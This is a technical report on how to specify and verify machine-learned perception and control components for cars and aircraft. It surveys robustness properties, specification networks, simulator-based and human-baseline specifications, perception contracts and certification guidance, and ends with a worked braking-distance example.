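# How to write specifications and contracts for machine-learned perception and control components

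## What a contract is, and what is missing when behavior is learned from data

A machine-learned component is software whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The two main kinds in cars, aircraft and robots are perception components and controllers. A perception component turns sensor data, usually camera images, into an estimate of the system's state, such as the distance to the car ahead. A controller turns that estimate into an action, such as steering or braking, and engineers may either program or train it. The learned part is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical weights are adjusted during training until the outputs fit the examples.

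Safety engineers expect a component to come with a specification, a statement of what it must do that is precise enough for someone to tell when the component fails to do it. Nobody knows how to write the obvious specification for a learned perception component.

### Specifications and contracts

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice of proving programs against specifications to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. A specification usually has a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, and the program is correct if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. For a sorting routine, the precondition is that the input is a finite list of numbers. The postcondition is that the output is in ascending order and contains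 the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before. If the postcondition required only ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. One counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but produces an output that breaks the postcondition, is enough to refute the claim that a program is correct.

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees when A holds. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes Pacti, a tool for calculating with contracts, where each contract also lists the input and output variables that may appear in A and G. For a brake, the assumption might be a dry road, a command for full braking and a speed of at least 0.8 meters per second. The guarantee might be that a tenth of a second later the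 speed has dropped by at least 0.8 meters per second. The brake satisfies the contract if A implies G. On ice A is false, so the brake cannot violate the contract there, whatever it does. For the same reason, any component satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives each component of an automatic emergency brake its own contract. Perception must output a distance that is accurate to within a given error. The controller must command full braking whenever that distance is below a danger threshold, which depends on the current speed. The brake must then reduce the speed by a given amount. An engineer still has to prove that the three components together keep the car from hitting the one in front. The car has three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the car ahead has at least a certain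 width, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the air is free of rain and snow. The third sensor is a learned camera system, which has no guarantee, although the designers believe it will work well.

### The closed loop

Perception and control work inside a loop, where each action changes what the sensors pick up next. With s for the true state of the physical system, four lines describe one step:

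- sensing: o = g(s, e)
- perception: ŝ = h(o)
- control: u = π(ŝ)
- dynamics: s′ = f(s, u)

The sensor g produces an observation o, such as an image, that depends on the true state s and on e. The variable e stands for everything in the scene that the state leaves out, such as the angle of the sun, fog, worn paint, or a poster of a person on a bus shelter. The perception component h computes the state estimate ŝ from o, the controller π maps ŝ to an action u, and the dynamics f give the next true state s′ from s and u. Combining these steps gives s′ = f(s, π(h(g(s, e)))).

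*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses this loop for lane keeping and cruise control, with sensor and perception merged into one function. In the lane-keeping example, a state is unsafe if the car's offset from the middle of the lane reaches half the lane width. The system is safe for a given set of starting states and a given range of e if no run enters an unsafe state.

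That requirement is stated only in terms of s, but the network takes o as input and outputs ŝ. Most of the difficulty comes from this mismatch. Miao and colleagues observe that without h, the system is a classical control system, for which engineers have many proof techniques. A reasonable bound on the error in ŝ would be enough to make those techniques usable again, but off-the-shelf networks come without such a bound.

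The four lines make two simplifications. Miao and colleagues hold e fixed for a whole run, although rain can start partway through. The function h also takes one image at a time, whereas many deployed systems combine several. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists perception that uses the history of observations as a problem for future work.

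### The missing precondition

In English the natural specification of a pedestrian detector is short: for every image that shows a pedestrian, the detector reports one. The precondition is "the image shows a pedestrian". But the detector's input is an array of numbers, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those arrays that show pedestrians. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, write the specification with the holes left in:

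∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Here f is the network and x is an image. The first question mark stands for the set of images the specification covers, and the second for the property Φ that the output should have. Nobody can write down either the set or Φ, which depends on where the pedestrians are in x. A procedure that specified both without error would be a perfect detector. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about an animal classifier in *Verification of Neural Networks*, arguing that anyone who could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network.

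*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an early study of how the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 applies to learned software, tries to define a pedestrian by body parts. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is very likely a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a person whose head is hidden from view. Being less than 8 feet tall is necessary but far from sufficient. A more serious problem is that "leg" and "torso" have no definition in pixels either, so the parts still need to be defined. The study calls this the grounding problem. The height rule also relies on another component to estimate height, because an image contains no measurements in feet.

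Developers do have labeled data. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training set as an imprecise, implicit specification. The set shows the intended behavior at only finitely many points, so two networks can agree on all of them and disagree anywhere else, and the data give no basis for calling either one wrong there. Even toy problems have far more possible inputs than training examples. There are about 10^1888 possible 28-by-28 images with 256 gray levels, nearly all of them meaningless noise, while MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits in that format, has 60,000 training images. Adding data covers more points but does not supply a condition that would tell an engineer which of the remaining images matter.

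Code review does not solve this problem, because nobody can trace a network's weights to functional requirements the way reviewers trace source code. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft aviation guideline for learned components from SAE International and EUROCAE, starts from the observation that existing certification relies on source code that can be traced this way.

More accurate networks do not supply the missing specification. A very accurate model could label new images for a weaker one, but we would then need to say what makes the accurate model's labels right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting large general-purpose models draft specifications, provided that something else checks the drafts. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems with learned parts, calls a formal specification for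 perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" and analyzes the component inside the closed loop, against a requirement on the whole system.

A more modest specification limits the error in the network's estimate. Mitra and colleagues write that nobody can realistically define lane markings by the color of pixels, but it is easy to require that the estimated distance from the lane center be within some r of the true distance. This requirement relates the estimated state ŝ to the true state s without referring to the image. A perception contract generalizes it by giving the permitted estimates for each true state. Because the true state is not an input of the network, analyzing the network alone cannot prove that the contract holds.

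### Learned controllers have a different problem

When a learned controller receives a state estimate instead of an image, its inputs are a few physical quantities with known units, so preconditions are easy to write. A much-studied example is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft that takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs. It scores each possible maneuver, and the aircraft carries out the one with the lowest score. Albarghouthi reproduces one property for this network: if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, then the score for doing nothing is below 1,500. Every term has a meaning, and a verification tool can try to prove the statement for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers.

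Such a property constrains only one output at one moment. Whether the aircraft stays clear of the intruder depends on the whole sequence of maneuvers and on how both aircraft respond. Suppose a braking controller provably commands full braking whenever the obstacle is less than 20 meters away. At 20 meters per second, with a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, the car needs 25 meters to stop. If it starts braking at 20 meters, it hits the obstacle even though the controller satisfies the property at every step. Requirements on controllers therefore tend to cover behavior over time; Bollig gives the pattern "whenever x reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below it". Such a requirement is precise, but proving it requires tracking how the network's outputs affect the system over many steps.

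So perception lacks a statement to prove, while control has one that is still far from proved. A single network that maps images directly to steering has both problems.

### A test score, a property and a safe system

People make three kinds of claims about learned components: that the network scores well on a test set, that the network satisfies a stated property, and that the system is safe. They often offer evidence for one kind of claim as if it established another.

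A score is an average over the cases someone collected. A detector that is right on 99.9 percent of images, at ten images a second, is wrong about 36 times an hour, and its score is the same whether the errors are scattered or all fall on one pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, includes requirements that address this problem. One caps the rate of missed pedestrians at 7 percent within 50 meters. Another requires that in 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 meters is missed in more than one image. If misses were independent and occurred at the full 7 percent, about 4 percent of runs would contain two or more, so the second requirement is considerably stricter than the first. A third requires the reported position of every pedestrian within 80 meters to be within 50 centimeters of the actual one,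 so a single counterexample refutes it, unlike the other two.

A component can meet its specification and the system can still be unsafe, as the braking controller with the 20-meter threshold shows. Zheng and colleagues accept formally verified properties of a model as practical assurance only if someone has connected them to the requirements of the surrounding system. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image meets the specification "every pedestrian is reported" but makes the car undrivable. A system can also be safe even though a component breaks its specification, if this happens only in situations where nothing depends on the component's output.

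Driving research has measured the gap between the first claim and the third. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained PlanTF, a learned planner that maps the positions of surrounding objects to a path, on real driving logs in twelve different runs. In open-loop scoring, the planner's path is not carried out, and the error is its average distance from the human driver's path. In closed-loop scoring, a simulator carries out the plan. Six of the twelve retrained planners had a lower open-loop error than the original, but all twelve drove worse in closed loop. In one run, the error improved from 3.56 to 3.37 meters while the driving score fell from 0.53 to 0.36. Li and colleagues present this as proof that the reversal happens, but do not estimate how often.

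*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that an open-loop test scores a planner on the states the expert driver reached, while in a closed-loop test the planner faces the states its own actions lead to. A small deviation puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next deviation may be larger.

Test scores are still useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results and found that a newer open-loop score, which counts collisions and departures from the road, ranked eight driving systems in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight is a small sample, and a correct ranking does not show that even the best of the eight is safe. This evidence is too weak to support the statement in the aviation draft's slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance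 at thresholds and error acceptance". In the draft's defense, SAE International and EUROCAE set the requirements at system level and exclude functions above a middle level of criticality. The statement depends on the thresholds, which have to come from an analysis of the closed loop.

### The order of the work

The writer of a contract for a learned component first chooses what the specification refers to, because it can rarely be stated in terms of pixels. The writer then uses the safety requirement of the whole system to derive how much perception error the closed loop can tolerate. This limit can be a fixed set of permitted estimates or a probabilistic bound, and it can apply to single steps or to a whole run. Next, the writer verifies the closed loop with the learned controller in it. If the argument has to cover the image as well, the verification includes a camera surrogate, which is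 a model that stands in for the real camera and scene. The contracts of the separate components must then combine into one statement about the system. All of this depends on assumptions about the environment, which the writer lists and tests as far as possible. Checking continues in operation, where the true state is no longer available for comparison.

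## Choosing what the specification refers to

Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian, so a specification for a perception component must refer to something else. Researchers have tried averages over a dataset, the neighborhood of a single image, a second network, a simulator, human vision, and the true state of the world. The choice determines which failures count as violations and what evidence could reveal them.

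The formulas below use the same notation as the closed loop, where o = g(s, e) is the image and ŝ = h(o) is the estimate. The function d measures the distance between two images or two states.

### Accuracy under a data distribution

Developers already measure this property. Let P be a probability distribution over pairs of an image and its true state, and let the loss ℓ be the penalty for a given estimate. The requirement limits the expected loss, called the risk:

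E[ℓ(h(o), s)] ≤ α, for (o, s) drawn from P

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. People supply the right answers by labeling images, so the specification doesn't have to define a pedestrian, and sampling is enough to check the requirement. If a network gets all of n independently drawn test images right, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Checking a limit of one error in 10,000 at that confidence therefore takes about 30,000 test images with no errors. Successive frames of one video are not independent.

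Like any test score, the risk does not show which inputs the network gets wrong. Suppose 1 percent of the images in P show fog, and the network is wrong on half of those and right on all others. Its error rate is 0.5 percent, so it passes a limit of 1 percent despite failing on half the foggy images. Separate limits for fog, night and short distances would reveal such failures, but each needs its own test set. A bound measured on P also stops applying when conditions change, for instance when the car moves to a country with different signs.

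An accuracy requirement is a sensible minimum for any learned component, but it is enough on its own only when errors are about equally harmful wherever they occur.

### Stability around a given image

Local robustness requires that small changes to one particular image leave the network's answer unchanged. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, state it for a classifier like this:

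d(o\*, o) ≤ ε implies h(o\*) = h(o), for every image o

Here o\* is the given image and ε is the largest change allowed. If d is the largest change to any single pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. With the Manhattan distance, which Bollig uses, ε limits the sum of all the pixel changes, and the whole change may be in a single pixel. An image that breaks the rule is called an adversarial example.

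Much research on verifying neural networks has focused on this property, because every term in it refers to pixels or outputs and a tool can prove it from the network's weights alone. Girard-Satabin and colleagues reported the state of such proofs as of 2019. On MNIST digits, two methods reached 97 percent robustness against changes of 0.1 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, robustness was 50 percent against changes of 0.006, or about 1.5 of the 256 brightness levels.

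The formula does not contain the right answer, so a network can satisfy it and still be wrong. For example, a crude detector might report a pedestrian whenever the average brightness of the image exceeds 0.5. If a night scene with a pedestrian has an average brightness of 0.2, changing every pixel by at most 0.1 raises the average to at most 0.3. The detector is therefore provably robust in that neighborhood, but it misses the pedestrian in every image there. A detector that gives the same answer for all images is robust everywhere, for any ε.

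Replacing h(o\*) in the formula with the correct label y\* fixes this, because every image within ε of o\* must then get the answer y\*, and the crude detector fails. But the guarantee still covers only images within ε of one that someone has labeled. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also consider a global version, in which any two images within ε of each other must get the same answer, but they call it intractable to verify. The global version is also undesirable over the full space of pixel arrays. A series of steps smaller than ε can turn any image into any other, so only a network that gives the same answer for every image satisfies it.

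Pixel neighborhoods also describe weather badly. Brightening a whole scene by 0.2 moves the image outside a neighborhood with ε = 0.1, although a driver would hardly notice the change. Local robustness, with the label included, suits sensor noise and small deliberate tampering, but it cannot replace a requirement that perception be correct.

### Rules on inputs that have a meaning

When the inputs are distances and speeds, an engineer can write an ordinary precondition and postcondition, as for the aircraft collision-avoidance network described earlier. For a controller π and an input x, the general form is:

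A(x) implies B(x, π(x)), for every x

A rule can also compare two inputs, in which case the engineer does not need to know the right output for either. For a braking controller that receives a distance x and a speed v, one such rule is:

x₁ ≤ x₂ and v₁ ≥ v₂ imply π(x₁, v₁) ≥ π(x₂, v₂)

A closer obstacle, at the same or a higher speed, must never lead to weaker braking. A controller that never brakes also satisfies this rule, so a second rule must require full braking below some distance.

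Bollig lists other comparisons. One requires that reordering the inputs leave the output unchanged, which would suit a planner that receives a list of nearby cars. Another requires two networks to give the same answer on a given set of inputs, so that an engineer can replace a large network with a smaller one. Bollig proves that an algorithm can always determine whether the rule holds if the rule uses only linear inequalities and the network uses only the common ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But the algorithm may take a very long time. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst cases.

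A proved rule excludes one kind of wrong output for every input in a region, including untested ones. It does not protect against false inputs. If perception reports that an obstacle is 40 meters away when it is 15 meters away, the controller can satisfy every rule and still cause a crash. Such rules are the natural choice for controllers, planners, and any other component whose inputs have units.

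### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues carry this kind of rule over to images by letting a second network decide when the rule applies. Their example is a network h that maps camera images directly to driving commands and has to slow the car for stop signs. They train another network c for the single task of recognizing stop signs, and require:

if c(o) = "yes", then h(o) = "decelerate", for every image o

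They call c a specification network. Their tool translates every neuron of both networks into constraints and uses a solver to search for an image on which c outputs yes and h does not decelerate. If no such image exists, the rule is proved for all images. Otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample.

Xie and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One rule required the network under test to output a class whenever the specialist network recognized that class. On the digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. On the traffic signs, all the networks satisfied the rule, which they attributed to the images' low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks for this rule had three hidden layers of at most a dozen neurons each, so the experiment demonstrates the method but not its use on a road-going system.

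A specification can also use a network to test whether an image is realistic. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so poorly when the input is unlike its training data. At first, the counterexamples to one rule about digits were mostly random noise. When the researchers limited the rule to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked much more like digits.

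Both networks may make the same mistakes. If neither recognizes a stop sign under snow, the rule does not apply to that image and the proof still succeeds. To reduce this risk, Xie and colleagues say that c needs a different training set from h, and preferably a different architecture and different training settings. They did not measure how much this helps.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but a successful proof shows only that h decelerates on every image where c answers yes. This means h can miss a stop sign only where c misses it too, so its miss rate is no higher than c's. Separate training data make the solver more likely to expose errors peculiar to h, but they don't reduce c's misses, which someone still has to measure on labeled images. Snow-covered signs, for instance, are probably rare in both training sets. A false alarm by c makes the rule stricter than necessary, while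 a miss exempts the image from the rule, so an engineer should set c to answer yes when in doubt.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) use a second network that is far less independent. They examined a network from Audi that turns camera images into the car's next waypoint and orientation. To express "the road bends to the right", they trained a small classifier, called an input property characterizer, which takes as input the values of neurons in one of the Audi network's last layers rather than the pixels. The verifier then has to analyze only the layers after that one, which keeps the problem small even if the whole network has millions of neurons.

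Many combinations of neuron values never occur in practice and would produce meaningless counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the values to the ranges they had observed on data from a stretch of the German A9 highway. Within these ranges, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight there, and suspected a weakness in the network itself. Because the proof covers only the observed ranges, the car needs a monitor that warns when a value leaves its range.

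This design can cause the characterizer and the steering output to fail on the same input. If the early layers produce the same neuron values for a right-hand bend as for a straight road, both will be wrong. The characterizer also cannot reliably detect some concepts, and it did little better than chance on traffic in adjacent lanes. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to late layers tending to discard information that the output does not need. Their proof assumes that the characterizer is correct on every possible input. Without that assumption, they offer a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that the road bends right and the characterizer fails to detect it.

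A specification network is worth having when the concept is narrow and its detector can be tested much more than the main network. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies could provide reference networks, which would spread the cost of testing over many products.

### A simulator as the definition

*CAMUS*, the framework of Girard-Satabin and colleagues, fills the two holes in the pedestrian specification with the settings of a simulator:

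Φ(s, h(g(s, e))), for every s in S and every e in E

Here g is the simulator's drawing routine, S and E are the ranges of its settings, and Φ is the property the output should have. *CAMUS* combines s and e into one list of parameters. Under this specification, a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. The settings also contain the correct output, such as the pedestrian's true position, so Φ can require the reported position to be within half a meter of it.

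A proof of this formula covers every scene the simulator could produce, while tests cover only the scenes that someone ran. Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the example of a fatal crash in which, according to the manufacturer, the camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A tester may never think of that combination, but the formula includes it if truck color and sky brightness are both simulator settings.

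If the simulator does not render glare, the proof can succeed for a network that fails in glare. The formula defines correctness relative to the simulator, so the simulator's resemblance to the real camera has to be assessed separately. The proof is also computationally demanding, because the verifier has to reason about the simulator and the network together, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect a realistic simulator to have thousands or even millions of variables. Their proof covers a toy driving scene. The approach suits components whose surroundings are easy to render, such as painted markings on a flat surface.

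### Human performance as the standard

In a local robustness specification, the engineer chooses ε, the maximum size of the perturbation. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human perception instead. If a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

They first needed a scale for visual change that works for frost, blur and brightness alike. Theirs runs from 0, for changes that people cannot see or that improve the image, up to 1. For all other changes the value is 1 minus a standard score of how much visual information the altered image keeps. About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight kinds of alteration, the threshold t is the amount of visual change at which human accuracy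 drops significantly. For frost it came out at 0.84. The requirement is:

accuracy of h on images altered by at most t ≥ accuracy of h on the original images

A second version compares the network's outputs on altered images with its outputs on the originals, so it needs no labels. Its threshold for frost is 0.91.

Both versions are relative to the network's results on the original images, so a poor network can satisfy them. Hu and colleagues give a small example in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classifies one third of the original images and one third of the brightened or darkened ones, so it meets the accuracy requirement at 33 percent. A contract that uses this standard must also set a minimum accuracy on the originals.

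With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.61 points. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure because the data do not show with 95 percent confidence that accuracy held up. They end the human range only where a drop in people's accuracy is statistically detectable. Both conventions make the requirement stricter for the network, but the second overstates people's tolerance when an experiment has few participants, because a drop must then be larger to be detected.

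The thresholds apply only to one task and one kind of image. The frost threshold was 0.61 on the much coarser CIFAR-10 photographs instead of 0.84, so a new camera may require a new experiment. Recognizing a car at a glance is also easier than judging its distance. The standard sets no requirement for the network in fog too dense for people to see anything, although the car still has to be safe. The standard is best suited to visible disturbances that are too large for a pixel-based ε, in tasks that people already do by eye.

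### A relation between the true state and the estimate

The remaining option, which perception contracts generalize, leaves out the image and limits the error in the estimate:

d(h(g(s, e)), s) ≤ r(s), for every s in S and every e in E

This has the same form as the simulator formula, except that g is now the real camera and scene. Nobody can write down that g, but a tester can find violations without doing so. On a test track, a precise positioning system records s while the car records ŝ, and the tester compares the two logs.

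The tolerance can depend on the state, since an error of 5 meters may be harmless when the obstacle is 100 meters away but fatal at 10 meters. The requirement uses the same physical units as the controller and the dynamics, so an engineer can insert it directly into a closed-loop analysis, which is not possible with a classification accuracy or a pixel-based ε.

The tolerance r(s) has to come from the safety requirement of the whole system. The formula covers every e in the stated range, but tests cover only the scenes that occurred, so developers often settle for a weaker claim, that the error stays within r(s) with probability at least 1 − α under some distribution P. This is the accuracy requirement again, with a loss of 1 whenever the error exceeds r(s), and it depends on P in the same way. It improves on an ordinary error rate by counting only errors that matter to the controller.

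This relation should be the default wherever perception feeds a controller and the tester can measure the true state. It is harder to apply when the relevant state, such as whether a pedestrian intends to cross, cannot be measured.

### Foundation models as authors of specifications

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, many of which handle both text and images. In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose two uses for them. The first is to turn sensor data into an explicit list of objects, with their properties and relations, which the agenda calls a symbolic world model. Safety requirements can then refer to "the pedestrian in front of the car" instead of pixels. The second is to help write the specification by extracting requirements from documents, translating expert knowledge into logical conditions and pointing out missing assumptions.

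Zheng and colleagues want the interface between perception and the rest of the system to specify units, coordinate systems, how long an output is valid, a measure of uncertainty and the treatment of unknown objects, as well as a format. A perception component that cannot meet its contract should report "unknown" instead of guessing. They stress that such a contract only documents assumptions and intended properties, and is not yet a guarantee.

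The objects in a list still have to be defined. If a learned model decides what is listed as a pedestrian, it acts as a specification network, and the requirements about pedestrians don't cover any that it misses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the list and advise against treating it as the truth.

The agenda calls for independent checks of each drafted specification's syntax, types, satisfiability, traceability to the system requirements and agreement with observed behavior. These checks can catch contradictions but are weaker at catching omissions. A consistent specification may still leave out people in wheelchairs if the source documents also omit them. The agenda proposes research and reports no experiments that would show how often drafts have such gaps.

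### What certification asks for

Certification bodies also lack this precondition, and they compensate largely by setting requirements on the data and on the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a camera system that finds the runway, the domain might be daylight, at least five kilometers of visibility and a certain range of approach angles.

In a September 2026 summary of its approach for aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function within its declared domain, and for controls on how the developer collects, selects and labels the data. Its suggested questions for applicants cover representative datasets, performance, robustness and generalization (whether performance carries over to new data). In this report's terms, EASA accepts accuracy under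 a distribution together with some form of stability, and the declared domain determines which distribution applies.

Data can be representative without being complete. In a representative dataset, conditions occur as often as they do in operation, so low sun on a wet runway may appear in a handful of images or none. A complete dataset includes every relevant condition, but rare conditions then appear more often than they do in operation, so a simple average over the dataset misestimates the risk in service. A developer needs both properties, and completeness requires a lot of data, since five conditions with four levels each already give 1,024 combinations. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, notes that EASA requires certain properties of the domain description but gives developers no format or method for writing one.

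Most of the aviation texts are not final. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that may run without a person present. In a separate notice from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

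The draft guideline ARP6983 / ED-324 specifies learned components by performance thresholds and accepted error rates. As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE has scheduled a report for June 2027 on what the guideline lacks for reinforcement learning, so developers of learned controllers have longer to wait than developers of perception components.

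ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as built but misreads a scene. Its specifications consist of scenarios and acceptance criteria. The developer identifies conditions that could trigger a hazard, sets a criterion for the remaining risk, and collects evidence that both known and still unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough to meet it. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, then use them to set requirements for the datasets.

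An auditor can check a data requirement, which is an advantage over a specification that nobody can write. But a data requirement constrains only how a network is developed, so a contract also needs at least one of the behavioral properties to constrain what the network does.

### The options side by side

| The specification refers to | Requirement | Rules out | Leaves open | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
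| A data distribution | Expected loss ≤ α under P | Frequent errors on average | Where the errors fall; other distributions | A minimum for every learned component |
| The neighborhood of an image | Same answer, or the correct label, for all images within ε | Sensitivity to small pixel changes | Correctness, unless the label is included; all other images | Sensor noise and small tampering |
| Inputs with a meaning | A(x) implies B(x, π(x)) | A particular wrong output over a whole region | Whether the inputs are true; behavior over time | Controllers and planners |
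| A second network | If c(o) = "yes", then h(o) = the required output | Failures on images that c recognizes | Everything that c misses | Narrow concepts with a well-tested detector |
| A simulator | Φ(s, h(g(s, e))) for all settings | Failures in any scene the simulator can draw | Differences between simulator and camera | Surroundings that are easy to draw |
| Human performance | No loss of accuracy under changes that people tolerate | Failures caused by changes that do not affect people | Accuracy on the originals; scenes in which people fail | Visible disturbances in tasks people do by eye |
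| The true state | d(ŝ, s) ≤ r(s) | Errors beyond the tolerance | The value of r(s); scenes that no test covered | Perception that feeds a controller |

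## Deriving the allowed perception error from the system's safety requirement

To derive the tolerance r(s) in the requirement d(ŝ, s) ≤ r(s), engineers first prove that the system would be safe with perfect perception. They then work out which wrong estimates the proof still holds for.

### Starting from perfect perception

If perception is perfect, ŝ equals s, and one step of the closed loop is s′ = f(s, π(s)). The usual way to prove such a system safe is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. A set I does the job if:

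- I contains every starting state
- I contains no unsafe state
- f(s, π(s)) is in I for every s in I

The system starts in I and every step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

With real perception, the controller responds to ŝ instead of s, and the next state is f(s, π(ŝ)). The proof survives a wrong estimate as long as this next state is still in I. For each true state s, the harmless estimates therefore form the set:

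M\*(s) = {ŝ : f(s, π(ŝ)) is in I}

A perception error affects safety only by changing what the controller does. An error of 50 meters is harmless if the resulting action is still safe, but even 10 centimeters is harmful if it suppresses a braking command that the car needed.

### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract M gives a set M(s) of permitted estimates for each true state s. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, introduced the term. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, split the definition into two conditions, which for an invariant I and a range E of scene conditions are:

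- conformance: h(g(s, e)) is in M(s), for every s in I and every e in E
- correctness: f(s, π(ŝ)) is in I, for every s in I and every ŝ in M(s)

Together, conformance and correctness prove the real system safe. If the current state is in I, conformance puts the estimate in M(s), and correctness then puts the next state in I. The same argument applies at every later step, so the state remains in I.

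Enlarging M(s) makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder. If M(s) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but correctness fails unless the estimates make no difference to safety. If M(s) contains only s, correctness follows from the proof with perfect perception, but no real network conforms. A useful M(s) includes everything the network outputs in state s and stays within M\*(s).

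Engineers can prove correctness because it doesn't involve images. The dynamics, the controller, the invariant and the contract are all formulas or code, so a solver can search for a pair (s, ŝ) that breaks the condition. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, correctness is proved. Conformance involves the real camera and scene g, so engineers can test it but not prove it, because tests can't cover every e in E. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can only bound how often perception violates the contract.

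Astorga and colleagues' safety theorem also assumes that f, the model of the physical system, covers everything the real system can do. If the road is more slippery than f allows, the car can crash even if perception conforms to a correct contract.

The correctness proof covers the worst permitted estimate at every step, including the same error in a hundred successive images, so it does not assume that errors are independent. The drawback is that the contract also forbids errors that would be harmless if they occurred only once.

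Engineers who have no invariant can compute one. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the estimate is the true state plus an error, and that an opponent chooses this error within fixed bounds at every moment. They compute all the states from which the opponent can force a failure within a given time. All other states are safe for that time. If the controller is simple enough for an exact calculation, the method also produces the sequence of errors that causes the failure. For a neural controller, they first bound its outputs over all permitted estimates, so the analysis may classify some safe states as unsafe but never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

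### A braking car

Suppose a car drives at a known speed v toward a stationary obstacle at true distance x. Perception reports an estimate x̂ of this distance every 0.1 seconds. The controller starts braking at 8 m/s² when x̂ is at most the stopping distance plus 5 meters, and keeps braking until the car stops. The car is safe if it stops at or before the obstacle.

The stopping distance is v²/(2 · 8) = v²/16. The invariant is x ≥ v²/16, which means the car can still stop in time. During braking, x and v²/16 shrink by the same amount, so the inequality still holds. Before braking, v²/16 stays constant while x shrinks by 0.1v between checks, so the car has to start braking before x falls below v²/16.

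If perception overestimates the distance by at most r, the estimate reaches the trigger no later than at a true distance of v²/16 + 5 − r. The car may pass this point just after a check and travel up to 0.1v before the next one. When it starts braking, it therefore has at least v²/16 + 5 − r − 0.1v left. This is enough if:

r ≤ 5 − 0.1v

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Trigger (m) | Permitted overestimate (m) |
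|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 4 |
| 20 | 25 | 30 | 3 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 61.25 | 2 |
| 40 | 100 | 105 | 1 |

At 50 m/s the tolerance is zero, because the car travels the whole 5-meter margin between two checks. At 20 m/s, an overestimate of 3.5 meters is too much. If the obstacle is 26.6 meters away, perception reports 30.1 meters and the car does not brake. At the next check the obstacle is 24.6 meters away and the car brakes, but it needs 25 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s.
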